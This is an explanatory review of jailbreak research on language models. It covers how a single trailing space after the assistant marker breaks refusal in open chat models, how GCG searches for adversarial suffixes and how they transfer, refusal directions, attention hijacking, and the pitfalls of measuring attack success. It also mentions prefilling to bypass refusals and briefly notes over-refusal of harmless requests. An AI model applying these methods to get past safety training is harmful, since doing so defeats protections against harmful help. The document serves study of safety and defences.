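# How single characters break the safety training of language models, and whether single tokens can defend it

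## How a chat model reads a prompt and learns to refuse

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes which small piece of text is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further, so that the continuation is a useful reply, or a refusal if the user asks for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Many jailbreaks are long, such as elaborate role-play or strings of odd characters found by a search program. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2025, first circulated in 2024), Lin, Brown and colleagues found that adding one space after the end of the prompt was enough to jailbreak many open models. Their result raises the questions of how so small a change can defeat refusal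 and whether one well-chosen unit of text could restore it.

### Tokens and the stray space

Language models process text as tokens rather than letters. A program called the tokenizer first cuts the text into these units, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary.

Most tokenizers build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, a compression technique that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted to text in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. The procedure starts from single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a large body of text, and merges the most frequent pair into one new symbol. It repeats this until it reaches a number of merges that the developer set beforehand. In English text, "t" and "h" merge early, then "th" and "e". In the versions that current models use, the space before the word merges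 too, so "the" with its leading space is a single token. These tokenizers split the training text to the left of each space before merging, so merged tokens can begin with a space but cannot end with one, as Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are you going to finish that?*.

So a space inside a sentence is almost never a token by itself, but a space at the very end of the input is, since no word follows for it to join. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, show the effect on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They gave it the opening of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the", and it put a probability of 0.98 on "one" as the next word. When they added one space at the end, the tokenizer produced the same nine tokens plus a tenth for the space, and the probability of "one" dropped to 0.0000005. The most likely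 continuation now began "ills of the world".

This happens because the tokenizer had always packed "one" together with the space before it in the training text, so the model had almost never seen a lone space followed by "one". After a lone space, the model therefore gives ordinary words a low probability. *SuperBPE* (2025) gives a minimal example, a vocabulary of A and B with a single merge, AB. The tokenizer writes AB wherever A is followed by B in the training text, so the model never sees the token A followed by the token B. When a prompt ends in A, the model gives B almost no probability, even if B always follows A in the text.

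Vieira and colleagues also describe a simple repair called token healing. The program drops the last token and requires the next one to begin with the text it dropped. In the proverb example this brings "one" back, which is good evidence that the fault lay in where the text had been cut and not in anything a space means. (The repair is not general: with the prompt "Hello, worl", backing up one token still does not recover "world".)

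Making models larger doesn't seem to fix this. Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence and gave them the start of the repetition, cut off at a natural word boundary that fell in the middle of a token. Accuracy fell by 60 to 95 percent, and larger models often did worse. The tests used Chinese, German and program code rather than English with trailing spaces, so they are evidence about the general mechanism, not about refusal.

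### The chat template

The words a user types reach the model inside a longer text. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, every model of this kind continues a sequence of tokens, whether or not it has had chat training. Developers turn it into a chat partner by training it on conversations in a fixed layout, the chat template, which puts set text and role markers around each message. Layouts differ even between models built on the same base. Vicuna, an open chat model, receives its input in this order:

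| Part | Content | Who normally writes it | Where text can be added |
|---|---|---|---|
| System text | "A chat between a curious user and an artificial intelligence assistant", then a sentence asking for helpful, polite answers | Developer or operator | |
| User marker | The word "user" in capitals and a colon | Template | |
| Request | How do I fix a leaking tap? | User | Inside the user's message |
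| Assistant marker | The word "assistant" in capitals and a colon | Template | After the assistant marker |
| Answer | The tokens that the model generates | Model | At the start of the answer |

Hugging Face notes that without the assistant marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

An ordinary chat user controls only the message. The company that runs the service fills in everything else, and even programmers who reach a model through a paid interface (an API) usually don't see the template. OpenAI tells developers who use its open-weight gpt-oss models through a provider that the provider's software will handle the format. Anyone who downloads and runs an open model controls every row of the table, as does an engineer who writes the template into a program and can accidentally leave a stray space in it. Patchy documentation makes such mistakes a real risk.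 Of the open models that Lin and colleagues studied, only Vicuna, Falcon, Llama-3 and ChatGLM had papers describing the template used in training.

Writing the first words of the answer on the model's behalf is called prefilling, and it has innocent uses. An older Anthropic help page recommends prefilling an opening curly bracket when a programmer wants structured data without an introduction. It also warns that a prefill ending in a space returned an error. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that from the Claude 4.6 generation on, a request that prefills the final answer gets an error, although earlier models still accept one. It also lists getting around unnecessary refusals as one of the ways people used prefills.

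In Vicuna's layout, a character placed right after the assistant marker is also the first character of the answer. The model receives one sequence of tokens, with no record of who put each token there. Lin and colleagues relied on this when they tested Claude-3.5 and GPT-3.5, using prefilling because they could not edit the templates. Other layouts separate the two positions. In the gpt-oss template, a header sits between the assistant marker and the text of the answer, and the model completes it by writing whether it is about to reason or to reply.

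The preprint of *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) reports that a space broke Vicuna-7B's refusals only when it came after the assistant marker. The model answered 3 percent of harmful requests when the prompt was unchanged, and the same share when a space followed the user's words. This fits the account of tokens above, since a space in the user's message leaves the familiar marker at the end of the prompt, where the model starts predicting.

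### From scores to the next token

At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score $z_i$, then

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities add up to 1, so one token can gain only at the expense of others.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only three tokens. After a harmful request, "I", which opens a refusal, has a score of 4, "Sure" has a score of 2, and the digit "1", which opens a numbered list, has a score of 1. The formula gives them probabilities of 84, 11 and 4 percent. If an extra character in the prompt raises the score of "1" to 5 and leaves the other scores unchanged, the probability of "1" rises to 71 percent and that of "I" falls to 26 percent. In this example, refusal becomes less likely only because another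 token's score rose, which is a different failure from the model no longer treating the request as harmful.

The program then picks a token, either by drawing at random according to the probabilities or by taking the most likely one each time (greedy decoding). It appends the token to the input and computes a fresh set of scores. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps,

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

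with *x* the filled template. Every later token depends on the first one, and an answer that has opened with "1" tends to go on as numbered lists go on. Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, which makes their results repeatable but also all-or-nothing: in the made-up example it would give a list every time, while random drawing would still open with "I" in about a quarter of runs.

### How training produces refusals

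A base model, trained only on a large amount of general text, has no particular habit of refusing requests. Developers usually add this habit in two stages.

Supervised fine-tuning comes first. People (or another model) write good answers to a large set of requests, and for the harmful requests the good answer is a refusal. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

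on those answers. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to the tokens of the written answer. Each step pushes up the score of the wanted token and pushes down the scores of its rivals, hardest on whichever rival is most likely at the time. After enough examples, "I" followed by "cannot" leads the field after a request for a phishing email.

Preference training comes second. The model produces two answers to the same request, a person or a grading model marks the better one, and training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns from these comparisons to give an answer *y* a score $r(x,y)$. The chat model then learns to maximise

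$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting away from it. Lin and colleagues name RLHF as the usual source of refusals.

Both stages adjust probabilities rather than install a rule against helping with phishing, and they do so on inputs laid out in one exact template, with no stray character at the end. The model may behave the same way on slightly different inputs, but the formulas don't guarantee it. Lin and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after a small rotation if they were trained only on upright ones. Later work found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, a weakness now known as shallow safety alignment.

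### Counting jailbreaks

Researchers measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of a list of harmful requests that the model answers when the attack is applied. Lin and colleagues used 100 requests from AdvBench, a public collection from 2023. Deciding what counts as an answer is difficult.

The method that takes the least compute is phrase matching. A script searches each output for wording typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "is illegal and unethical", and records a successful attack if it finds none. If a model asked for a phishing email prints forty closing brackets and a fragment of code, the script records a successful attack because the output contains no refusal phrase. In a less extreme case from the preprint, ChatGLM-6B was asked for a guide to identity theft and began a numbered list with the remark that identity theft is a serious crime and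 that people should protect their personal information. The lines shown in the preprint contain none of the listed phrases, so a script checking only those lines would score this as a jailbreak.

The check can also mistake a harmful answer for a refusal. The preprint's list includes "As an" and "Sorry", and a match anywhere in the output counts as a refusal. A complete phishing email containing "Sorry for the inconvenience" would therefore count as safe.

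The first authors read 80 outputs by hand and agreed with the phrase-matching script on 74. The other six included gibberish, code, harmless answers and refusals in other languages. That level of error is tolerable when an attack moves the rate by fifty points but worrying when it moves it by only five, and a sample of 80 is compatible with a true error rate of anything from about 3 to 15 percent. Lin and colleagues found that characters other than the space were more likely to produce gibberish, so the phrase-matched rates for those characters deserve a larger discount. The preprint defends counting gibberish on the ground that a model ought to refuse a harmful request and in these cases did not. This is a fair way to measure whether refusal broke, but it doesn't show whether anyone got dangerous instructions.

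A second method is to give another language model the request, the output and written criteria, and have it judge the output. Such a judge can recognise gibberish, or a refusal in Chinese, that a phrase list would miss. It also makes mistakes, and its judgments vary with the criteria, so two papers with different judges may report different rates for identical outputs. Human reading remains the standard for checking both methods, but it is slow, so most studies use it only on a sample of outputs.

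An ASR also needs to be compared with the base rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers without an attack. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the base rate was 3 percent for Vicuna-7B and 73 percent for Falcon-7B. An attack that brings Falcon to 84 percent therefore adds only 11 percentage points.

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so defences must also be tested for over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. For example, a model may refuse "How do I kill a Python process?", a question about software, because of the word "kill". A defence that lowers the ASR but refuses such questions makes the model less useful to ordinary users, and readers cannot detect this from the ASR alone.

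The last mistake is testing a defence only against attacks that existed before it. If a developer strips trailing spaces from every prompt, attacks that add a trailing space will always fail, but an attacker who knows about the defence will try a different character. Researchers call an attack designed with knowledge of the defence an adaptive attack. A low ASR against anything weaker is an optimistic estimate of how well the defence would work in use.

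## Suffixes found by search and their transfer between models, 2023 to 2025

In 2023, the year before the trailing-space result, Zou, Wang and colleagues automated the writing of jailbreaks. The program they describe in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* leaves a harmful request unchanged and appends an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that is mostly nonsense to a human reader. The program searched for suffixes on small open models, and some of those it found also worked on commercial chatbots whose internals it had no access to. This success on a second model is called transfer, and it is harder to explain than success on the first. A program that can try many thousands of strings on one model will probably find some weakness in it, but there is no obvious reason why another company's model should have the same weakness.

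### The search

The program searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its answer with a chosen opening, such as "Sure, here is a phishing email" when the request is for a phishing email. It minimises $-\log P(y^* \mid x, s)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $s$ is the suffix and $y^*$ is the chosen opening. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the same loss by adjusting the model instead of the suffix.

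Zou and colleagues used an opening that repeats the request because a suffix could make "Sure" alone likely by changing the request. A suffix that amounted to "never mind, tell me a joke" would do this, and the model would then tell a joke. After the longer opening, a model usually continues with the harmful content, as one would expect if its safety alignment is shallow.

The search is difficult because tokens are discrete. An attack on an image classifier can darken a pixel very slightly, but an attack on a language model has to replace one whole token with another. The program therefore uses the gradient, which is also used in training, to estimate which swaps of a single suffix token would lower the loss. The estimates are rough, so it runs the model on a sample of promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. Zou and colleagues call the method Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). They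 added up the losses for 25 requests, and for more than one model, to find single suffixes meant to work on all of them. Computing gradients requires full access to a model's weights, so the search cannot run on a closed commercial model, and an attack on one needs a suffix found elsewhere.

A suffix fitted to 25 requests on Vicuna-7B broke that model's safety training on 98 of 100 new requests, and one fitted on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat broke that model's on 84 of 100.

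### Transfer rates in 2023

For the transfer tests, Zou and colleagues made two suffixes on a pair of Vicuna models and a third on Vicuna and Guanaco models together, then a fourth by joining the three end to end. They tried them on 388 new harmful requests. These are the rates for the closed models, in percent:

| Target model | No attack | Best of the three short suffixes | At least one of the four works |
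|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

People usually quote the last column, which counts success leniently. A request counts as broken if any of four suffixes succeeds, and for PaLM-2, a Google model, a suffix succeeds if any of eight answers is bad. (The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 87.9 and 53.6 percent.) The middle column is closer to what a single suffix can do, though it still uses the best suffix for each target, chosen after the results were known.

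A longer suffix did not always work better. The joined suffix reached 79.6 percent on GPT-3.5 but only 24.2 percent on GPT-4, which often asked the user to clarify the request. The attack rarely worked on Claude 2, and Zou and colleagues suspected that a separate content filter in Claude's chat interface was partly responsible. The GPT models in the table are versions from March 2023. The researchers told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before publishing it and expected their printed examples to stop working, so none of these rates describes a current product.

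When Zou and colleagues asked models in plain words to begin with agreement, the attack success rate was 5.7 percent on GPT-3.5, 13.1 percent on GPT-4 and zero on the other three models. This suggests that the suffixes don't work simply as instructions in bad English, although some contained legible fragments, including what looks like a garbled order to begin with a word of agreement. An early follow-up on GPT-2, *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023), proposed that a trigger that looks like gibberish to people may still lie close, in the model's internal space, to the text that the attacker wants. That could explain why a nonsense string works on one model, but the paper didn't explain why it transfers to others and called this an open problem.

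Another model's tokenizer may split a suffix in different places, but this is a smaller obstacle than expected, even though the models' vocabularies differ widely. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) compared six models and found that on average only 49 percent of one model's vocabulary existed in another's. Yet suffixes from its multi-model search kept 84 percent token consistency when a different tokenizer split them again. The paper credits searching on several models, but suffixes found on a single model scored 81.1 percent, so most of the consistency must have another cause.

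Longer searches can also make transfer worse. In Zou and colleagues' four-model run, success on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then began to decline, even though the loss on the source models was still falling. The suffix was apparently fitting quirks of those models. *AnchorRep* (2026), a defence paper, found a similar pattern in transfer between requests on one model. Suffixes that ended with a high loss, and so looked like failures, worked on other requests 71.3 percent of the time. A stray space is not found by search, so it cannot overfit a source model, and its success on several models needs a separate explanation.

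### Models that imitate other models

Zou and colleagues' explanation was that Vicuna is partly an imitation of GPT-3.5, because its developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. Researchers who study image classifiers had long known that attacks transfer easily between a model and its imitation. This would explain why GPT-3.5 has the highest rate in the table.

Vicuna's training on GPT-3.5's outputs explains the paper's other figures less well. With suffixes searched on Vicuna alone, the best attack success rate was 34.3 percent on GPT-3.5, 34.5 percent on GPT-4 and 31.7 percent on PaLM-2. If that training were the main cause of transfer, GPT-3.5 should stand out, and it doesn't. PaLM-2 gave eight answers per try, which raises its rate, but GPT-4 did not. GPT-3.5 has the highest rate only when the search also uses Guanaco or when several suffixes are combined.

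The researchers proposed to settle the question by building imitations of Claude and GPT-4, searching for suffixes on those, and checking whether more of them transfer to the originals. They ran a similar test, in which suffixes found on Llama models trained on Claude's outputs had the highest average success across a group of closed models. But the hypothesis predicts higher success on Claude itself, which an average over the whole group does not show.

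A better test came two years later, with open models as both source and target. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and compared how well jailbreaks transferred from the imitator to the imitated model before and after this training. They tested three pairs of models from different families, such as a Qwen model imitating a Llama model. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator succeeded more often on the imitated model after the training. This held for a fixed collection of known jailbreaks and for GCG suffixes newly searched on the imitator.

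The imitator never saw how the original responds to harmful requests, so a copied style of refusing cannot explain why the same inputs break both models. Because the experiment compares the same model before and after fine-tuning, some of the gain could come from fine-tuning in general rather than from resemblance to the original. Even so, the result supports the imitation hypothesis much more directly than anything in the 2023 paper.

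### Similar representations

Imitation may be one case of a broader cause of transfer, similarity in how models represent text. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called its activations or its representation of the text so far. Two models built separately might arrange their representations of texts in similar ways, so an input that causes errors in one could also cause errors in the other.

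The numbers themselves are not comparable, since models differ in how many they use and in what order. Angell and colleagues got around this by comparing neighbours. They fed 10,000 harmless prompts to each model, took the activations at the last token of each prompt, about four fifths of the way through the layers, and listed for every prompt the 100 other prompts whose activations lay nearest. If one model places a question about yoga next to questions about stretching and diet, the measure asks whether the other does too. With $G$ and $G'$ as the two sets of neighbour links, similarity is the share of links that the models have in common:

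$$m = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

Angell and colleagues then ran 33 jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests, a total of 10,329 inputs, against 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each model answered every input ten times, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. For each pair of models, they measured how well a jailbreak's strength on the first model predicted its success on the second. Strength is the average score on the first model, and a jailbreak succeeds on the second if any of the ten answers scores at least 0.5. The measure is the chance that a jailbreak that succeeded on the second model had been stronger on the first than one that failed, so a value of 0.5 would mean the prediction was no better than chance.

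No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer by this measure, so high similarity is a warning sign. Low similarity does not rule out strong transfer, because some dissimilar pairs also had it. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

This explanation comes closest to prediction because a researcher can measure similarity with harmless prompts before trying any attack on the second model. But the measurement requires the second model's activations, which outsiders don't have for a commercial system. It also predicts how jailbreaks rank by strength, not how often they succeed. Two models could agree perfectly on the ranking while only a few of the jailbreaks work on the second. The main evidence comes from a fixed set of jailbreak strategies. Suffixes found by search appear only in the imitation experiment, where gains in transfer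 did not follow gains in similarity step by step.

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, and that safety training's failure to cover unusual inputs only partly explains them. The second claim seems to me right only in a limited sense, because similar models could also share gaps in their safety training, which would produce the same correlation between model similarity and jailbreak transfer.

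### A direction for refusal

Similarity between models leaves open what a suffix changes inside any one of them. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the internal difference between a request that a model refuses and one that it answers. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 open chat models, averaged the activations for each group at the template tokens after the instruction, and subtracted:

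$$r = \text{mean}(\text{harmful}) - \text{mean}(\text{harmless})$$

The result is a direction in activation space. They computed one for every layer and template position and kept the one that affected refusal the most while affecting everything else the least.

Erasing this direction from the activations made the models answer harmful requests that they would normally refuse. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Since both interventions changed whether the models refused, the direction has a causal role in refusal.

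Arditi and colleagues tested how a suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B affected the refusal direction. They ran 128 harmful instructions alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, the activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the plain instructions and for those with the random string. With the suffix, the activations looked much like those for harmless instructions. The researchers then examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. These eight normally draw on the harmful instruction, but when the suffix was added they drew mostly on the suffix.

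Arditi and colleagues say their account covers only one suffix on one small model. Later work has also complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless requests. In its review of the field, *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues in which a model's internal signal that a request is harmful was separate from its signal to refuse, so a jailbreak could suppress the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal intact. The basic method still works on newer models, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used it to extract refusal directions from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

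The refusal direction does not fully explain transfer. Each of the 13 models has its own, so a string that suppresses it in Qwen need not suppress it in Llama. Predicting transfer would require measuring how far a suffix pushes activations away from the refusal direction and checking whether larger pushes go with more transfer. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) defines such a measure, along with one for shifts perpendicular to the refusal direction.

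### Attention drawn to the suffix

In a much larger study, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found the same shift of attention that Arditi and colleagues had seen with one suffix. They made 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma2-2B, each optimized for a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2 percent of the requests, and the best worked on 20 to 60 percent.

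Ben-Tov and colleagues first investigated how a suffix influences the answer. In a language model, information can move from one token's position to another's only through attention, so blocking attention between two stretches of text cuts the connection between them. When they blocked the path from the suffix to the last template tokens before the answer in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, nearly all the attacks failed. Blocking the paths from the suffix to other parts of the text only occasionally had an effect.

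The researchers also tested whether the suffix works merely by supplying the word "Sure", which blocking the path would remove. They repeated the test with an agreeing opening already written into the answer, and for most suffixes, blocking the path still defeated more than 60 percent of the attacks. They then copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from a successful attack into a failed one for the same request, which restored the jailbreak in most cases. These last template tokens are right beside the position where Lin and colleagues' space had its harmful effect.

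Ben-Tov and colleagues then measured how much of the attention output at the last template token comes from the suffix. GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including hand-written jailbreaks, while the harmful request's contribution shrank. Across 350 suffixes, a suffix's contribution correlated at 0.55 with the share of requests on which it worked (95 percent confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). The pattern persisted among attempts that ended in refusal, so it doesn't just reflect whether an attack succeeded.

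A correlation of 0.55 is moderate and leaves most of the variation unexplained. Still, it lets a researcher rank suffixes by how well they are likely to work on other requests to the same model, without generating any answers. The paper calls this success across requests universality. The correlation isn't evidence that a suffix will work on a second model, though "universal" is easily misread that way.

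Ben-Tov and colleagues also used this finding to build a defence, which scales down the strongest 1 percent of attention contributions from the user's text to the template tokens to a tenth of their strength. On a test set of GCG prompts, the attack success rate fell from 60 percent to 9 percent for Gemma2, 16 percent for Qwen2.5 and 24 percent for Llama-3.1. Scores on two tests of ordinary ability fell by at most about 2 points. The suffixes in the test set came from searches on undefended models, so the result is an upper estimate of the protection against an adaptive attack.

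### Whether the kind of safety training decides

All of these explanations assume that suffixes transfer well between models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) doubted this in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They repeated the search on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models, made three suffixes for each combination, and tested them on 13 open models. They subtracted each model's base rate and replaced phrase matching with Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful text. They also chose a more varied set of 50 requests, because 25 of the original AdvBench requests contain the word "bomb".

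Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, which had not gone through preference training for safety. The average gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, all of which had. Searching for suffixes directly on preference-trained models did not help, and suffixes didn't transfer reliably even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-Chat. In the published version, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) report the same failure for other recent attacks.

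Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base model of Llama-2-7B on answers from Llama2-7B-Chat, with no preference training of its own. Without an adversarial suffix, the copy gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2 percent of requests across five collections of harmful requests, compared with zero for the original. GCG broke the copy within the first few steps of its search, while the original was slow and difficult to break. A model can therefore learn to refuse as reliably as its teacher but gain little of the teacher's resistance to suffixes, so a low rate of harmful answers without a suffix is almost no help in predicting that resistance.

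The evidence does not establish that preference training decides how far a suffix transfers. GPT-3.5 had preference training, yet it was the easiest closed target in 2023, a result that Meade and colleagues reproduced. Suffixes also failed on OpenChat-3.5, which had no preference training for safety. The comparison between Llama-2 and its copy does not separate the kind of training from the amount, since Meta's process involved far more than a round of imitation.

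Arditi and colleagues' comparison of jailbreaks suggests that GCG suffixes transfer to chat models with preference training, but less often than to those with only fine-tuning. Transferred suffixes succeeded on 13 to 17 percent of requests to Llama-2 chat models, which had preference training, and on 37 to 48 percent for Qwen chat models, which had only fine-tuning. Without a suffix, the rates were under 1 percent for Llama-2 and 7 to 10 percent for Qwen. The Llama-2 figures overstate transfer if the search that produced the suffixes included any Llama-2 model.

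Some of the failures that Meade and colleagues report are weaker evidence about transfer than they seem. Suffixes searched on Llama2-13B-Chat raised the attack success rate on that same model by only 4 points on average, so there was little effect to transfer. This agrees with Angell and colleagues' finding that a suffix's strength on the first model matters alongside the similarity between models. It does not explain the failure of the Vicuna suffixes, which were strong on Vicuna but did not work on Llama-2.

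### Families of models since 2025

More recent studies mostly find that suffixes transfer within a family of related models but little outside it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested suffixes found by search on Qwen3-4B against seven other models. They succeeded about 25 to 36 percent of the time within the Qwen family, even on a model with 235 billion parameters, but less than 2 percent of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and at most 7.7 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are success rates for prompt injection, in which planted text makes an AI agent carry out an outsider's instructions, not rates of broken refusals. The suffixes do come from GCG, however, and the results on these far newer models differ greatly from those in the 2023 table.

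Whether models derive from the same pretrained model seems to matter for refusal as well. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) found that one suffix could work across many merged models, which developers make by combining the weights of several specialised versions of the same pretrained model. *One Leak Away* (2025) trained small classifiers on the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat to predict which jailbreaks would work on models fine-tuned from it. For a fine-tuned model left out of their training, the classifiers were right around 75 percent of the time or more.

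Shared ancestry can't fully explain why suffixes transfer, though. *Snare* (2026) describes a defence that adds a small set of trained weights to an existing model. Suffixes found by searching on the original model worked there, but their success rate dropped to zero on the adapted version, although the two share nearly all their weights. Ordinary fine-tuning for a new task probably leaves the shared weakness in place, while training against suffixes can remove it, at least for suffixes found on the unprotected model. Angell and colleagues' measure of similarity compares finished models and ignores their ancestry, so it could in principle detect such a change. Applying it to a model before and after a defence like this one would be a good test of whether similarity drives transfer.

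## One character added after the prompt, 2024

Lin and colleagues at the National University of Singapore were running a different experiment when an error left a space at the end of Vicuna-7B's filled template, and the model started answering harmful requests that it usually refused. They then deliberately added the space on thirteen other open models. They present the result as a way to probe safety training, not as a practical attack, because anyone who adds the space must already control the template.

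### Results on fourteen open models

For each model, the researchers put the 100 AdvBench requests one at a time into its default chat template, added one space after the assistant marker, and scored the answers by phrase matching. These are the attack success rates that Lin and colleagues report, in percent, with the difference from the base rate in points:

| Model | Nothing added (base rate) | Space added (ASR) | Difference |
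|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3 | 100 | 97 |
| Llama-7B | 1 | 92 | 91 |
| Guanaco-13B | 12 | 93 | 81 |
| Vicuna-13B | 1 | 72 | 71 |
| Guanaco-7B | 36 | 100 | 64 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 22 | 79 | 57 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8 | 62 | 54 |
| Mistral-7B | 21 | 58 | 37 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0 | 37 | 37 |
| Falcon-7B | 73 | 84 | 11 |
| MPT-7B | 15 | 21 | 6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

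With the space added, Vicuna-7B went from refusing nearly every request to answering all of them. Guanaco-7B also answered 100 percent, but it already answered 36 requests in 100 without the space, and Falcon-7B rarely refused even then. The changes for MPT-7B and Llama-3-8B were six requests and three, too few to support a conclusion. Larger models were not reliably safer. The 13B Vicuna did somewhat better than the 7B, but Mixtral did worse than the much smaller Mistral-7B from the same company, and Qwen2-72B went from refusing all 100 requests to answering 37.

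The Llama-7B and Llama-3-8B rows may describe base models, which have had no chat training. The published paper says the study covers only chat models, but the preprint's download list links these two to base versions. If the links are right, Llama-3-8B's resistance is not evidence about Meta's safety training. The Llama-7B result would also be hard to explain, because a base model isn't trained to refuse, yet this one reportedly refused 99% of requests. Either the link is wrong or the phrase list matched something other than trained refusals.

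The rates in the table count every failure to refuse equally, but the answers vary a good deal in how harmful they are. ChatGLM-6B wrote a plausible phishing email. Vicuna-7B, asked for fake news, wrote that the moon had landed on the roof of the White House and would bring in millions of dollars from tourists. Mistral-7B, asked how to break into a government database, wrote a numbered outline that began with identifying a target and stayed about that general throughout.

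### Why a lone space might start a numbered list

Lin and colleagues start their explanation from the fact that a space is rarely a token by itself in ordinary text. To see where the exceptions occur, they ran 10,000 samples of C4, a large collection of English web text, through the models' tokenizers and noted which token came after each lone space. With five of the six tokenizers, it was a number in 96 to 100 percent of cases. With Falcon's, it was a number in 53 percent and a punctuation mark in 34 percent.

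Numbers rank highest because tokenizers merge a space with the text after it only when the pair is common, as it is for common words but not for most individual numbers. Llama's tokenizer also splits every number into single digits and leaves the space in front as a separate token, so "in 1969" becomes the word "in", a lone space and four digits. A model trained on billions of such sequences learns that a lone space usually precedes a digit.

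At the end of a chat prompt, the model is about to begin its answer, so the expected digit is naturally the "1" of a numbered list. Lin and colleagues found such lists in about 27 percent of 365,184 answers from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. An answer that opens with "1." tends to continue with a list of steps, and by writing those steps the model is already doing what the user asked.

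The ShareGPT figure is weaker evidence than the count from web text. It comes from a copy of the data without refusals, so it shows that lists are common in helpful answers but not that they are rare in refusals. It also includes lists that begin halfway through an answer, whereas the explanation depends on answers that start with a list.

Some of the other tests support the idea that the effect depends on the specific token rather than on whitespace in general. The preprint reports that adding two spaces to the end of the template raised Vicuna-7B's rate to only 21 percent, compared with 100 percent for one space, and that a tab raised it to 6 percent. These blanks look nearly identical to a person, but the tokenizer turns them into different tokens, which appear in different contexts in the model's training data.

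The trailing space seems to break refusal mostly because of which token it is and where it sits, not because it departs from the training format. Vicuna-7B stayed at its base rate of 3 percent when the space came at the start of the template or before the request, or when the researchers separated the parts of the template with two spaces instead of one. With newlines as separators, the rate fell to 1 percent. The format does matter to some extent, since putting requests into another model's template raised the share of harmful answers for most models. But once the researchers added the trailing space, every model gave harmful answers most often in its own, correct template.

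### Why the same space works on different models

The count from web text may also explain why the same character works on models from different companies. Vicuna, Guanaco and the first Llama use the same tokenizer as Llama-2, so their training text contained lone spaces in the same places. ChatGLM, Falcon, Mistral and MPT use other tokenizers, but developers fit these with similar merging procedures to text that includes a lot of English from the web, so they treat spaces in much the same way. Each model can then learn separately that digits follow lone spaces. Unlike the explanations for why suffixes found by search transfer between models, this one doesn't require one model to imitate another or to represent requests similarly.

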